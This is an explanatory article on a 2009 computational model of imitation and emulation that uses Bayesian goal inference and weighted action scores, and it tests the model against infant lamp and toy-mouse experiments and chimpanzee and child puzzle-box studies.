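# Manuel Lopes's computational model of social learning: imitation, emulation and goal inference

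## How the model weighs preferences, results and inferred goals

Social learning is learning from what other individuals do. Someone who watches a neighbour get through a stiff garden gate may learn that the gate opens, that a kick opens it, or that the neighbour wanted to reach the shed. What the watcher learns affects what they do next, and psychologists who study children and apes have separate names for the resulting behaviours. *A computational model of social-learning mechanisms*, published in 2009, argues that one calculation can produce the main ones. It was written by Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and José Santos-Victor, roboticists at the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and Ben Kenward, a developmental psychologist at Uppsala University. Melo also had a post at Carnegie Mellon University.

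The learner in Lopes and colleagues' model scores every available action separately on how well it suits the learner's own preferences, how well it brings about the observed result, and how well it serves the goal the learner attributes to the demonstrator. A weighted sum of the three scores determines what the learner does. Changing the weights can shift the same learner from ignoring a demonstration to reproducing its result by an easier route, or to copying the demonstrator's method. Lopes and colleagues claim that this is enough to reproduce well-known experiments with infants, preschoolers and chimpanzees, and that they cannot conceive of a simpler model that would.

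### Goals, actions and results

The starting point was a classification by two psychologists, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter. Call and Carpenter (2002), in *Three sources of information in social learning*, proposed that an observer can take three kinds of information from a demonstration: the actions, the results and the goals. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, later likened the older vocabulary to a chemistry of compounds with no elements. "Mimicry" and "emulation" are compounds on this view, and it is more useful to ask which elements an animal has picked up. Lopes, Melo and colleagues (2010), in *Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation*, a survey chapter, reproduce the scheme as a branching tree, which comes to this:

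| What the observer takes up | Reproduces the result | Does not reproduce the result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and action | Imitation | Failed imitation |
| Goal only | Goal emulation | Goal emulation |
| Action only | Mimicry | Mimicry |
| Neither goal nor action | Emulation | Other |

Someone who kicks a gate because a neighbour kicked it, without knowing what the kick was for, is mimicking. Someone who sees that the gate opens and then opens it by hand is emulating. Imitation requires recognising the goal as well as copying the action, so an imitator can leave out irrelevant details. Lopes and colleagues point out that people who repeat a spoken sentence do not normally repeat the speaker's cough.

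The 2009 model does not match this table exactly. It has no separate module for actions. The learner uses observed actions as evidence about the goal, and copies one only if the inferred goal includes it or if it is the best means to that goal. Lopes and colleagues define "goal" broadly enough to include performing a particular action for its own sake. They would therefore class a learner that repeats a pointless gesture as an imitator whose goal is the gesture itself, while Call and Carpenter might class it as a mimic. If the inferred goal is only a state of the world, what Lopes and colleagues call imitation is closer to the table's goal emulation.

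Call and Carpenter stressed that an observer can shift attention from one source to another between tasks, and even between attempts at the same task, so labelling a whole species "imitators" or "emulators" is too simple. The model's adjustable weights express this idea numerically. In 2003, Call and Carpenter also added context as a fourth element, because the circumstances of a demonstration change what its actions mean. In the model, context enters through the learner's beliefs about what the demonstrator could have done instead.

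### States, rewards and action scores

Lopes and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning. The world is in one of a finite number of states (for example, the gate is closed or the gate is open). Each action a that the agent can take moves the world from state x to state y with probability P_a(x,y). A reward function u describes the task by giving each state a number for how desirable it is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, but each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Lopes and colleagues suggest that γ can be read as the chance of surviving to the next step.

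Rewards alone do not tell an agent what to do, since a worthless state may lie on the way to a valuable one. That is the job of the action score Q:

Q(x,a) = u(x) + γ Σ_y P_a(x,y) V(y)

Here V(y) is the score of the best action available in state y. An action's score is the reward of the present state plus the discounted expected value of the next state, assuming the agent chooses the best action from then on. Computing Q is routine once u and the transition probabilities are known.

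The transition probabilities belong to the learner's world model, which represents its beliefs and may be wrong or incomplete. Lopes and colleagues simulate ignorance by deleting states or transitions from this model. They also fix the learner's repertoire of actions in advance, so it can learn new uses for movements it already has but cannot learn new movements. This is narrower than what many psychologists mean by learning through imitation.

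### Three scores and a weighted sum

The modellers set the values of the baseline score, QB, beforehand, independently of the demonstration. These values reflect effort, so easy actions score higher than hard ones and, in the simulations, doing nothing scores highest.

To compute the result score, QE, the learner treats the last state of the demonstration as the result to achieve. It assigns a reward of 1 to that state and 0 to every other, then computes action scores in the usual way. Because later rewards are discounted, a quick route to the final state scores higher than a slow one. The route the demonstrator took doesn't affect the scores. Two actions that work equally well get equal scores, but if one works only nine times in ten, Lopes and colleagues give it 0.9 and the reliable one 1.

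The intention score, QI, ranks actions by how well they serve the demonstrator's inferred goal. Most of the machinery of the model goes into finding that goal. The learner then adds everything up:

Q_out = λB QB + λE QE + λI QI

The weights λB, λE and λI are positive and sum to 1, and the learner performs the action with the highest total. If nearly all the weight is on λB, the learner ignores what it saw. Moving the weight to λE produces emulation, moving it to λI produces imitation, and intermediate weights produce mixtures.

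A weighted sum like this is meaningful only if the three scores share a scale. Multiplying all the values of QI by ten would make the learner behave as if λI had grown. In the 2010 chapter, Lopes and colleagues say they choose the baseline values to lie in the same range as the other two scores. A weight of, say, 0.4 therefore cannot be measured in a child independently of how the modeller scaled the scores.

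### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an agent's observed behaviour to the reward function it was pursuing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to behaviour. This is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) dealt with this by assigning a probability to each candidate reward function instead of looking for a single correct one. *A unified framework for imitation-like behaviors* (Melo, Lopes and colleagues, 2007) adapted that method to imitation, and the 2009 model uses the adapted version.

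The core of it is a formula for how likely a demonstrator with a given goal would be to choose action a in state x:

L(x,a) = exp(ηQ(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(x,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions b available to the demonstrator. Better actions are more likely, but worse ones remain possible. The confidence parameter η, which the modeller sets, controls how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At η = 0 the demonstrator picks at random and the learner can infer nothing. When η is large, the demonstrator almost always takes the best action. For a demonstration with several steps, the learner multiplies the likelihoods of the steps. As Ramachandran and Amir spell out, this assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows the same rule throughout. Somebody idly experimenting with the gate would violate this assumption.

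Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with a prior, the probability of each goal before the demonstration. Lopes and colleagues use a uniform prior, which makes every goal equally probable at the start, so the ranking of goals after the demonstration depends only on the likelihoods. The learner adopts the most probable goal, choosing at random if several tie. This random choice is the only source of chance in the learner's behaviour, and it is why Lopes and colleagues ran each simulated condition 1,000 times and reported percentages.

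The learner judges the demonstrator's choices by what the demonstrator was able to do. Once it has settled on a goal, it calculates its own action scores from what it can do itself.

### One demonstration, two possible goals

Lopes and colleagues illustrate this with a minimal world that has two states, X and Y, and two actions, A and B, each of which leads from X to Y. For example, X could be the closed gate and Y the open one, with A a kick and B a push by hand. The learner sees the demonstrator do A, but the goal could have been either to "reach Y" or to "reach Y by A".

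For illustration, suppose an action scores 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it does not, and η = 2. If the goal was "reach Y", both actions score 1 and the likelihood of seeing A is 0.5. If the goal was "reach Y by A", A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the likelihood is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. With equal priors, the probability that the goal was "reach Y by A" is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.5), or about 0.64. The demonstrator kicked (A) when a push (B) would also have reached Y, so the kick was probably part of the goal.

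Now suppose that the demonstrator's hands were full and B was not available. A was then the only way to get to Y, so its likelihood is 1 under either goal, and the two goals tie. This short calculation is the model's account of the experiment in which infants watch an adult switch on a lamp with the head, with hands either free or occupied.

The evidence in the hands-free case is weaker than the learner's behaviour suggests, because the most probable goal has a probability of only 0.64. Raising η hardly helps, since with these two candidates a single demonstration can never raise the probability above two thirds. Repetition helps more, and after three demonstrations of A the probability is about 0.85. But the learner takes the most probable goal and discards the rest, so it acts the same way at 0.64 as it would at 0.99.

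That matters once the weights are applied. Suppose the learner finds pushing easier, so that QB is 0 for A and 1 for B. QE is 1 for both, so it cancels out. With "reach Y by A" as the adopted goal, the learner kicks the gate whenever λI is larger than λB. If λB is 0.2, λI must be above 0.2. A learner that averaged over both goals would give B an intention score of 0.36 instead of 0, and would need a λI above 0.31. Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging. They warn that when several quite different reward functions fit the behaviour, the single most probable one may be unrepresentative, and they prove that to lose as little as possible by the demonstrator's standards, a learner should act on the mean reward. The two methods differ most when the goals are tied. An averaging learner would do the same thing on every run, while the 2009 learner adopts "reach Y by A" on about half its runs and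 "reach Y" on the others.

The uniform prior pushes in the same direction. "Reach Y by A" is a more specific goal than "reach Y", and a specific goal that fits always makes the observed action more likely than a vague one does. To reverse the result, the prior would have to make "reach Y" at least 1.76 times as probable as "reach Y by A". That seems a fairly modest bias towards simple goals, and perhaps a sensible one, since most people who open gates just want them open. Lopes and colleagues note that their method can easily accommodate such prior information, but they did not use any. Their learner therefore tends to treat the method as part of the goal whenever the demonstrator had a choice of methods.

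### A gap in the definition of reward

There is a problem with the worked example. The formulas in the paper's own appendix cannot produce it.

In the main text, Lopes and colleagues allow a goal to consist of states, of transitions between states, or of actions for their own sake. In the appendix they define the reward u on states alone. Apply that to the gate. Both actions lead from X to Y with certainty, so

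Q(X,A) = u(X) + γV(Y) = Q(X,B)

and this holds for every possible u. The likelihood of A is 0.5 whatever the goal, and watching the demonstrator choose A teaches the learner nothing. "Reach Y by A" is not even a goal that one can write down in this notation. Yet the main text reports an intention score of 1 for A and 0 for B.

The repair is to let the reward depend on the action, as r(x,a,y), and to compute

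Q(x,a) = Σ_y P_a(x,y) [r(x,a,y) + γV(y)]

For the goal "reach Y by A", r is 1 for getting from X to Y by A and 0 for getting there by B. The two action scores then differ by exactly 1, and with η = 2 the likelihood is again 0.88. A reward that depended only on the two states could not distinguish A from B, because both lead from X to Y. If rewards are assigned to transitions, each transition must therefore be labelled with its action, like the arrows in the paper's diagrams.

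The restriction to state-only rewards fairly clearly came from earlier work. Ramachandran and Amir made rewards "functions of state alone" because behaviour usually carries little information about the value of actions themselves, and a richer reward function invites overfitting. That reasoning suits work that aims to recover what an expert wants to achieve, but it does not suit research on imitation, where the value of the action itself is in dispute. Melo and colleagues started with the full r(x,a,y), then dropped the action and the next state "to simplify the discussion". The state-only version reappears in the 2009 appendix and in the 2010 chapter, where Lopes and colleagues repeat that the means may be part of the demonstrator's goal.

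The printed definition has no reward that depends on actions, though a footnote in the 2009 paper points to an extended online appendix that may have had a fuller one. The simulations presumably used a fuller definition, since two of them (the lamp, and a toy mouse that an adult moves in one of two styles) need a reward that depends on actions and give the results the main text describes. The puzzle box simulation works with the printed definition because its world model has a separate state for having performed the unnecessary step, and a reward on states can pick that out.

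For the gate, changing the reward function is cleaner than splitting Y in the same way, into "open after a kick" and "open after a push". The result score rewards the final observed state, which would now be "open after a kick", so the emulating learner would start kicking too. The split would therefore erase the difference between emulation and imitation that the model is meant to explain, unless the modeller also gave the result score a coarser description of the world.

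### The same inference in human observers

Other researchers were testing at the time whether people reason about goals in this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used nearly the same mathematics to predict what human observers would say. Their likelihood has the same exponential form, with β in place of η. Sixteen participants watched a dot, which the experimenters introduced as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked destinations. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

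One comparison closely resembles the case of the kick and the push. When a dot moved around a solid wall, people thought the destination behind it quite plausible. When the wall had a gap that the dot could have used, they rated the same destination lower from early in the path, because a dot heading there would have taken the short cut. People seem to weigh the option that an agent passed up. The version of the model that best matched their ratings in this experiment allowed the dot's goal to change along the way, whereas the demonstrator's goal in the 2009 imitation model never changes.

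Baker and colleagues also penalized the agent for every move, whereas Lopes and colleagues count effort only when the learner chooses its own action. Their likelihood has no term for the demonstrator's effort, so a hard method and an easy one are equally good evidence about the goal. Suppose the likelihood did include effort, and A took 0.5 more effort than B. Under "reach Y", the scores would become 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the likelihood of A would drop to 0.27. Under "reach Y by A", the scores would become 0.5 and 0, and the likelihood of A would be 0.73. The probability that A was part of the goal would then rise from 0.64 to 0.73, which agrees with the common-sense view that a demonstrator is more likely to have chosen a method deliberately if it is awkward.

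In their 2010 chapter, Lopes and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and cite an earlier version of the theory, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe. They add the step from belief to behaviour. The people watching the maze only had to say where the dot was going, but a child in front of a lamp has to act, and knowing what the adult intended does not determine whether to go along with it. In the model, the weights determine that. Lopes and colleagues state that they propose no method for choosing the weights, and say only that the right values for an individual will depend on its social, environmental and internal context. So the model can show that some setting of the weights produces a given pattern of behaviour, but it cannot predict, before the experiment, which setting a particular child or chimpanzee will have.

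## Infants, a toy mouse and a lamp switched on with the head

Psychologists often test what an infant takes from a demonstration by showing the same odd action in two settings and seeing whether the infant repeats it in both. Lopes and colleagues simulated two well-known experiments of this kind. In one experiment the setting changes what the action leads to, and in the other it changes what else the adult could have done.

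### The mouse and the house

Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, played an imitation game with infants of those two ages. (The 2009 paper gives the younger age as 14 months, apparently by mistake.) The adult might, for example, hop a toy mouse across a mat while making matching noises. Sometimes the mouse ended up in a toy house, and sometimes there was no house. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually just put the mouse in it, without the hopping or the noises. When there was no house, they copied both. Carpenter and colleagues think the infants saw getting the mouse into the house as the goal when there was one, and could find no goal other than the hopping when there wasn't.

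A later experiment found the same pattern, though at low rates. In *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013) gave 37 infants aged 13 months an adapted version with three toy animals. With a house, 35% of the infants put the animal in it and 8% made the animal hop. On a bare board, 19% made the animal hop and 3% moved it to the far end. In both conditions, most infants did neither.

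Infants in this task might put things in the house just because it has an inside, whatever the adult meant. Sakkalou and colleagues therefore added a tower, which has no inside, and got nearly the same result (30% and 11%). This only partly answers the worry, because a tower still has a top to stand things on. A second task, a month later, gives better evidence because it had no house that could explain the result. The same infants watched an adult perform two actions on a new toy, with a tone of voice that marked one as deliberate and the other as an accident. As a group they didn't favour the deliberate action, but those who had followed the goal in the animal task tended to (the correlation was 0.46).

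In the simulation, either a simple or a stylised movement takes the mouse from its starting place to a state called "moved". The house condition has one more state, "in house", which the mouse reaches from "moved". Simple movements are easier for the learner than stylised ones, and doing nothing is easiest. The learner watches one stylised demonstration and then acts. Lopes and colleagues keep λB at 0.2 and raise λI from 0 to 0.8, so λE falls from 0.8 to 0.

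Without the house, the learner usually copies the stylised movement. With the house, it copies more often as λI rises. This agrees with the infants' behaviour except when λE is close to zero. The learner then copies the movement almost every time, with or without the house.

That exception matters more than the paper suggests. At λE = 0 the learner has only its baseline preferences and the inferred goal. The baseline preferences are the same in both conditions, and goal inference alone can't explain why infants copy the manner less when there is a house. It should make them copy it more. The adult could have used a simple movement in either condition, and the likelihood formula treats an option that the demonstrator passed up as evidence that the manner mattered. The house adds a second leg to the trip and so a second passed-up option. With the illustrative scores from the gate example, two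 stylised steps instead of one raise the probability that the manner was part of the goal from 0.64 to 0.76.

So the difference between the conditions must come from the result score. Lopes and colleagues state that this score favours the simple movement when there is a house and is "irrelevant" when there isn't. Their printed definition does not produce this difference, because both movements bring the mouse to its final place in the same number of steps and should tie in both conditions. It is sensible to count a mouse in a house as a result and a mouse on a bare table as hardly one, but in that case the modellers have made that judgement for the learner.

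The simulation supports the usual interpretation, in which the infant infers the adult's intention and copies only as much as it takes to fulfil it, less strongly than Lopes and colleagues conclude. They say it confirms the logic of that interpretation, but an infant with some interest in results would behave this way almost regardless of what it thought the adult intended.

### The lamp

The lamp experiment does depend on goal inference, at least in the simulation. It began as a test of memory. In *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay*, Meltzoff (1988) showed 14-month-olds a series of six objects, one of them a box with a translucent orange panel on top. The experimenter leaned forward and touched the panel with his forehead, which lit a bulb inside. The infants could not touch the objects that day. A week later, eight of the 12 who had seen the head-touch did it themselves. None of the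 24 infants in two control groups did, although half of them had seen the panel light up while the experimenter's hands rested on the sides of the box.

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király argue that infants copy a new method only if it looks like the most rational one available. Infants watched an adult switch on a lamp with her head, which is harder than using a hand. Her hands were either free on the table or both holding a blanket around her while she pretended to be cold. A week later, nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands used their heads (69%), compared with three of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%).

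Lopes and colleagues represent the blanket by deleting "use hand" from what the adult could do. With her hands free she had three options: use her head, use her hand, or do nothing. With the blanket she had two. Suppose that the goal was either "touch the panel" or "touch the panel with the head". With the same scores and the same η as for the gate, the calculation gives:

| Adult's hands | Likelihood of the head-touch if the goal was "touch the panel" | Likelihood if the goal was "touch the panel with the head" | Probability that the head was part of the goal |
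|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Occupied | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

As with the gate, if the adult could have used her hands but didn't, that counts against the vaguer goal. When her hands were occupied, she didn't have that option, so the two goals tie.

The infant's hands are free either way, so choosing between hand and head is like choosing between pushing and kicking the gate. If the baseline score is 1 for the hand and 0 for the head, then in the hands-free case the hand totals λB + λE and the head totals λE + λI, so the head scores higher once λI exceeds λB. Doing nothing takes the least effort but has no other advantage, so it scores lower as long as λB is small.

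A learner with one fixed set of weights would use its head on every run of the hands-free condition, or on none. The model can produce the observed 69% only if infants differ in their weights. If 69% of them have λI above λB, and chance decides between the tied goals, about 35% should use their heads in the hands-occupied condition. That is five of the 14 infants, and three actually did. This is a respectable fit for such small groups, but it depends on there being exactly two candidate goals.

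A plainer mismatch is that the simulated learner can't use both its head and its hand, because it performs only its highest-scoring action. In the real experiment, every infant touched the lamp with a hand, and some also used their heads. The famous percentages are the shares of infants who did both.

### What the infant need not believe

Gergely and colleagues suggested that infants who saw that the adult's hands were free may have concluded that using the head had some advantage for turning on the light. Lopes and colleagues point out that their model doesn't need this belief. When the adult could have used her hand but didn't, the model infers that she meant to use her head, without inferring why.

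A similar experiment with younger infants lends this some support. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), an adult made a toy dog jump into a house through the chimney. The door was locked during this demonstration for half of the 32 infants and open for the other half. It was always open when the infant's turn came. Of the infants who had seen the adult choose the chimney freely, 81% used it in at least one of their two trials, compared with 44% of those who had seen her use it because the door was locked. Eight infants used both routes within a single trial, always the door first. They had just seen that the door worked, so they are unlikely to have used the chimney next because they thought it worked better.

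The model has difficulty explaining when the effect appeared in the same experiment. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first trial, and the effect came mainly from the second, after the adult had repeated the demonstration. The 2009 learner chooses the most probable goal after one demonstration, so repeating the demonstration shouldn't change its behaviour. A learner that averaged over the candidate goals, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, would copy the adult's use of the chimney more readily as the evidence built up.

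The other belief that Lopes and colleagues consider unnecessary is that the adult wanted to turn on the light. She may only have wanted to touch the panel. Their simulation cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it treats "panel touched" and "light on" as a single state. A 2011 experiment by Markus Paulus and colleagues comes closer. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) reports that when the adult touched the lamp with her head, fewer infants copied her if the lamp stayed dark than if it lit up. If infants cared only about contact, the light should have made little difference. But a demonstration is duller if the lamp stays dark, and infants may be less inclined to copy a dull demonstration whatever they take its goal to be.

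### Nothing, then the hand, then the head

So far the model has been fitted to known results, but it also makes a prediction. Lopes and colleagues ran the lamp simulation again with λE set to 0, so that the learner gave weight only to saving effort and to the adult's goal. As λI rises, the learner at first does nothing, then touches the panel with its hand, and finally uses its head. Touching the panel by hand would look like emulation to an observer, but this learner gives no weight to results. It is partly imitating the adult, copying only the part of the action that takes little effort.

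The middle stage, using the hand, depends on what the learner takes the goal to be. If only using the head counts, using the hand takes effort and brings no reward, so the learner goes straight from doing nothing to using its head. If any contact with the panel counts, the learner never starts using its head. A learner passes through all three stages only if the inferred goal gives partial credit for using the hand, for instance by rewarding both contact with the panel and use of the head. The paper's broad definition of a goal allows such a goal.

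Suppose the intention scores are 1 for the head, 0.75 for the hand and 0 for doing nothing, and the baseline scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. The hand then scores highest overall when λI is between 0.40 and 0.67. If the hand's intention score drops to 0.5, this middle stage disappears. An experiment that failed to find the stage would therefore not refute the model, since a modeller could reply that the children gave the hand a low intention score.

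Lopes and colleagues propose looking for the sequence of three stages in an imitation game with a rather boring task, while varying how engaging the demonstrator is. A later study of the head-touch by Ildikó Király, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely varied something similar. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues report in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) that infants in that study copied most strongly when the adult communicated with them, and that the contrast between free and occupied hands was much weaker when she neither spoke to nor looked at them. This fits the idea that engagement raises λI, but it does not test the order of the stages, because a lamp that lights up is interesting in itself and infants reach for it anyway. The bare board in the toy animal task, on which most 13-month-olds did nothing scorable, might provide a better test.

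### Do infants reason about the adult's hands at all?

The simulation assumes that infants notice whether the adult could have used her hands and draw a conclusion from it. Two groups of psychologists have offered explanations that don't rely on this assumption.

Paulus and colleagues, who included Harold Bekkering from the original team, think posture is what matters. An infant who bends to touch a lamp with the head needs both hands on the table for support. The adult's hands were on the table in the hands-free condition but not when she held the blanket. Paulus and colleagues propose that seeing an action activates the infant's own programme for that movement, a process they call motor resonance, and that this activation is stronger when the postures match. They tested the idea with demonstrations in which a large button held the blanket shut, the adult held her hands in the air, or she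 rested them on two balls on the table.

In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket up to the neck might distract infants from what she does with her head. They tested 58 infants, who got the lamp immediately after the demonstration. To let one group get used to her appearance, the adult was already wrapped in the blanket during the five-minute warm-up, when she kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. For another group, her hands were free, but she put two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction.

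The first four rows below give Beisert and colleagues' results, and the last three give those of Paulus and colleagues.

| What the infants saw | Could the adult have used her hands? | Infants who copied the head-touch |
|---|---|---|
| Loose blanket, hands on the table | Yes | 10 of 14 |
| Blanket held shut with both hands | No | 4 of 14 |
| The same, but from the warm-up onwards | No | 11 of 15 |
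| Loose blanket, smiley faces on the table | Yes | 8 of 15 |
| Blanket held shut by a button, hands underneath | Yes, but out of sight | Few |
| Hands in the air | Yes | Few |
| Hands on the table, a ball in each | Not without letting go | Many |

The third row is a serious problem for goal inference, because these infants had more time than the other infants to learn that the adult's hands were unavailable, yet they copied her head-touch as often as if her hands had been free. It is also a problem for motor resonance, because her hands were not on the table. The evidence from the smiley faces is much weaker, since the rate of 53% fell between those of the two original conditions and did not differ significantly from either. Beisert and colleagues have therefore shown more clearly that familiarity with the blanket restores copying than that distraction reduces it.

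The rows for raised hands and the balls also conflict with the model, if one describes the adult's options in the obvious way. The button result is easier to explain. Buttelmann and Zmyj object that infants may not realise hands under a blanket are free, and may not know what a button is for. Since the model works from the learner's beliefs, an infant who thinks the hands are occupied should behave as if they were.

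Buttelmann and Zmyj find it harder to explain a variation in which the adult, with the blanket buttoned, tried to light the lamp with her hand, failed, and then lit it with her head. In the model, both the result and the inferred goal now favour using the head, yet fewer infants used their heads than in the ordinary hands-free condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that the lamp was off when the infants got it, so the infants may have tried it by hand and decided it was broken. That is possible, but Meltzoff had also disconnected the panel before the infants' turn, and two thirds of them still used their heads.

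Heimann and colleagues then failed to find the basic difference. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory after a delay of roughly half an hour, and 33 at home or in day care after roughly ten minutes. The infants copied the head-touch in 46.2% of cases when the adult's hands had been visible and in 45.9% when a blanket had covered them. This is a problem for all the proposed explanations, since distraction and motor resonance also predict less copying with the blanket. The adult in these experiments did not shiver or say that she was cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less clear. Groups of this size would very probably have revealed a gap of 48 percentage points like the one in the original experiment, but could easily have missed a gap of 20.

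Two other groups have also found the original contrast. Beisert and colleagues got 71% against 29% in their two standard conditions, and Király, Csibra and Gergely got 65% against 24%. Adding these two experiments to the original and to Heimann and colleagues' gives 60% against 34%. This is a crude sum over different procedures, but it suggests that the difference is real in at least some circumstances and smaller than it first looked.

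Researchers still dispute its cause. The best evidence that infants reason about options may be the dog and chimney experiment, which used no blanket and in which the adult made the same movements with the dog in both conditions. That evidence comes from the second trial of 32 infants.

The model could also accommodate distraction. Lopes and colleagues say that they did not model attention explicitly and that it entered through how they defined the learner's world. A modeller could reproduce the rates that Beisert and colleagues found by giving a low λI to infants who are staring at the blanket and a high one to infants who are used to it. Goal inference would then contribute nothing to the difference between the conditions. The lamp simulation shows that an infant who reasoned about the adult's options would behave roughly like the infants in the original experiment, but an infant distracted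 by the blanket would also behave that way.

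## Children, chimpanzees and the unnecessary step in opening a box

In the lamp experiment, what the learner infers depends on what else the adult could have done. The third experiment that Lopes and colleagues simulated compared children with chimpanzees and varied how much of an object's workings the learner could see. It started the research on over-imitation.

### The stick and the two holes

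Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. An adult took a bolt off the top, pushed a stick into the hole underneath, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull a reward out through a second hole. The actions on the top were useless because the stick only hit a barrier there, which the learners could see in the clear box. The reward lay in a dark tube in both boxes, so the learners couldn't see it and go straight for it.

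The learners were 12 wild-born chimpanzees aged 2 to 6, at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 3 and 4 from two Scottish nurseries. Each had three turns with each box, and half of them began with the opaque one. Horner and Whiten worked out what share of all stick insertions went into the useless upper hole. The medians were:

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
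| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

Using each hole once would give a score of 50%. The children used the upper hole more than twice as often as the front one, whichever box they had. The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box mostly stopped using the upper hole, which was unnecessary, when they got the clear box. Those that began with the clear box hardly ever used the upper hole, and they continued to ignore it when they got the opaque box.

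In a pilot study, some children told the experimenter that the game was about copying her, so in the main experiment she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and left the room during their turns. They were also probably not too young to understand the box. Horner and Whiten cite an experiment by Want and Harris in which 3-year-olds left out an irrelevant action after the demonstrator had said "Oops". The chimpanzees passed two tests of the relevant knowledge. They usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it, and a rake that could reach the food over one that a transparent panel would block.

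### The box in the model

Lopes and colleagues give the learner a world with three states: the start, "upper hole inserted in" and "item obtained". For the transparent box, the learner's world model contains two routes to the item, one through the upper hole and one straight to the front. For the opaque box, they remove the direct route. Both insertions take the same effort. The weights vary as they did for the toy mouse.

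With the opaque box, the learner uses both holes on every run, at every value of λI, because it knows only one way to the item. With the transparent box, the result score favours going straight to the front hole, but the intention score favours using both because the demonstrator passed up a shorter route. Copying therefore rises with λI. Lopes and colleagues conclude that the simulation fits both species if children have a higher λI than chimpanzees.

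The useless step lowers the result score only by delaying the reward. If γ is 0.9, the item is worth 1 and the trial ends when the learner gets it, going straight to the front hole scores 0.9 and starting with the upper hole scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the intention score is 1 for starting with the upper hole and 0 for skipping it, the learner copies the useless step once λI exceeds 0.09 times λE. With λB at 0.2, that happens at a λI of about 0.07. A much more impatient learner, with a γ of 0.5, starts copying at 0.16. On these scores, a chimpanzee that skips the step gives very little weight to the demonstrator's goal, though scaling the scores differently would change the threshold.

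The weight λI may not be quite zero, because the chimpanzees' choice between sliding and lifting the front door varied with what they had seen the adult do. Those that had seen the adult lift it did so in 96% of cases (the median again), compared with 33% for those that had seen it slide. Both methods open the door, so a learner interested only in the result should have no preference between them. A small positive λI would make the learner favour the method it had seen and still let it skip the upper hole. This would count in the model's favour, but Lopes and colleagues left the door out of their simulation. Another possible explanation is that a chimpanzee that has only seen the door slide may not realise that it lifts.

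### What the modellers put in by hand

The modellers removed the direct route from the opaque box, which is a reasonable way to represent ignorance. Horner and Whiten regarded the chimpanzees' use of the upper hole on the opaque box as imitation, and their dropping of it on the clear box as a switch to emulation. In the model, the chimpanzees need not have switched. A learner with λI at 0, which pursues only the result, also uses both holes if it believes that the upper one is a step towards that result. The same weights therefore produce both behaviours, depending on what the learner knows about the box.

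The same reasoning applies to the chimpanzees that began with the clear box, provided the modeller restores the direct route to the world model when they move on to the opaque box. The modeller has to do this by hand because the world model does not update with what the chimpanzees learned from the clear box.

Lopes and colleagues account for a single contrast, between children and chimpanzees with a transparent box, by adjusting a single weight. They could have fitted the opposite result just as easily. They also admit that the model does not explain why children should want to copy a step that does nothing. In their words, λI is "simply set high to enable this motivation". They add that a simple automatic tendency to imitate would be enough, which weakens the box result as evidence that children infer goals.

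### Do children think the useless step works?

In *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues reserve the term for copying steps that the learner can see are unnecessary, so copying with the opaque box doesn't count. Even with a clear box, though, a child may believe that the step matters in some way that isn't obvious, since some objects, such as remote controls, work without touching anything.

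Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally relevant. They trained children aged 3 to 5 to spot unnecessary actions, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children still copied unnecessary actions on new objects, even after being told to do only what was necessary.

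In the model, a child who thinks that the upper hole matters has a world model without the direct route, even though the box is transparent, and would use both holes even with λI at 0. Over-imitation on the transparent box can therefore come from either a high λI or a false belief, and we cannot tell which from the rates that Horner and Whiten recorded.

Another experiment by Lyons and colleagues can distinguish a high λI from a false belief about how the box works. Five-year-olds watched an adult perform useless actions on an empty container beside the one that held the reward. The two containers were joined by a bridge for some children and separated by a gap for others. The experimenter told the children not to do anything silly or extra, then left them alone. They copied the useless actions when there was a bridge, but with a gap they performed them no more often than children would without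 a demonstration. The adult had acted just as deliberately in both cases, so a high λI predicts copying in both. A false belief predicts the difference, because children know that pushing one object does not move another that it isn't touching.

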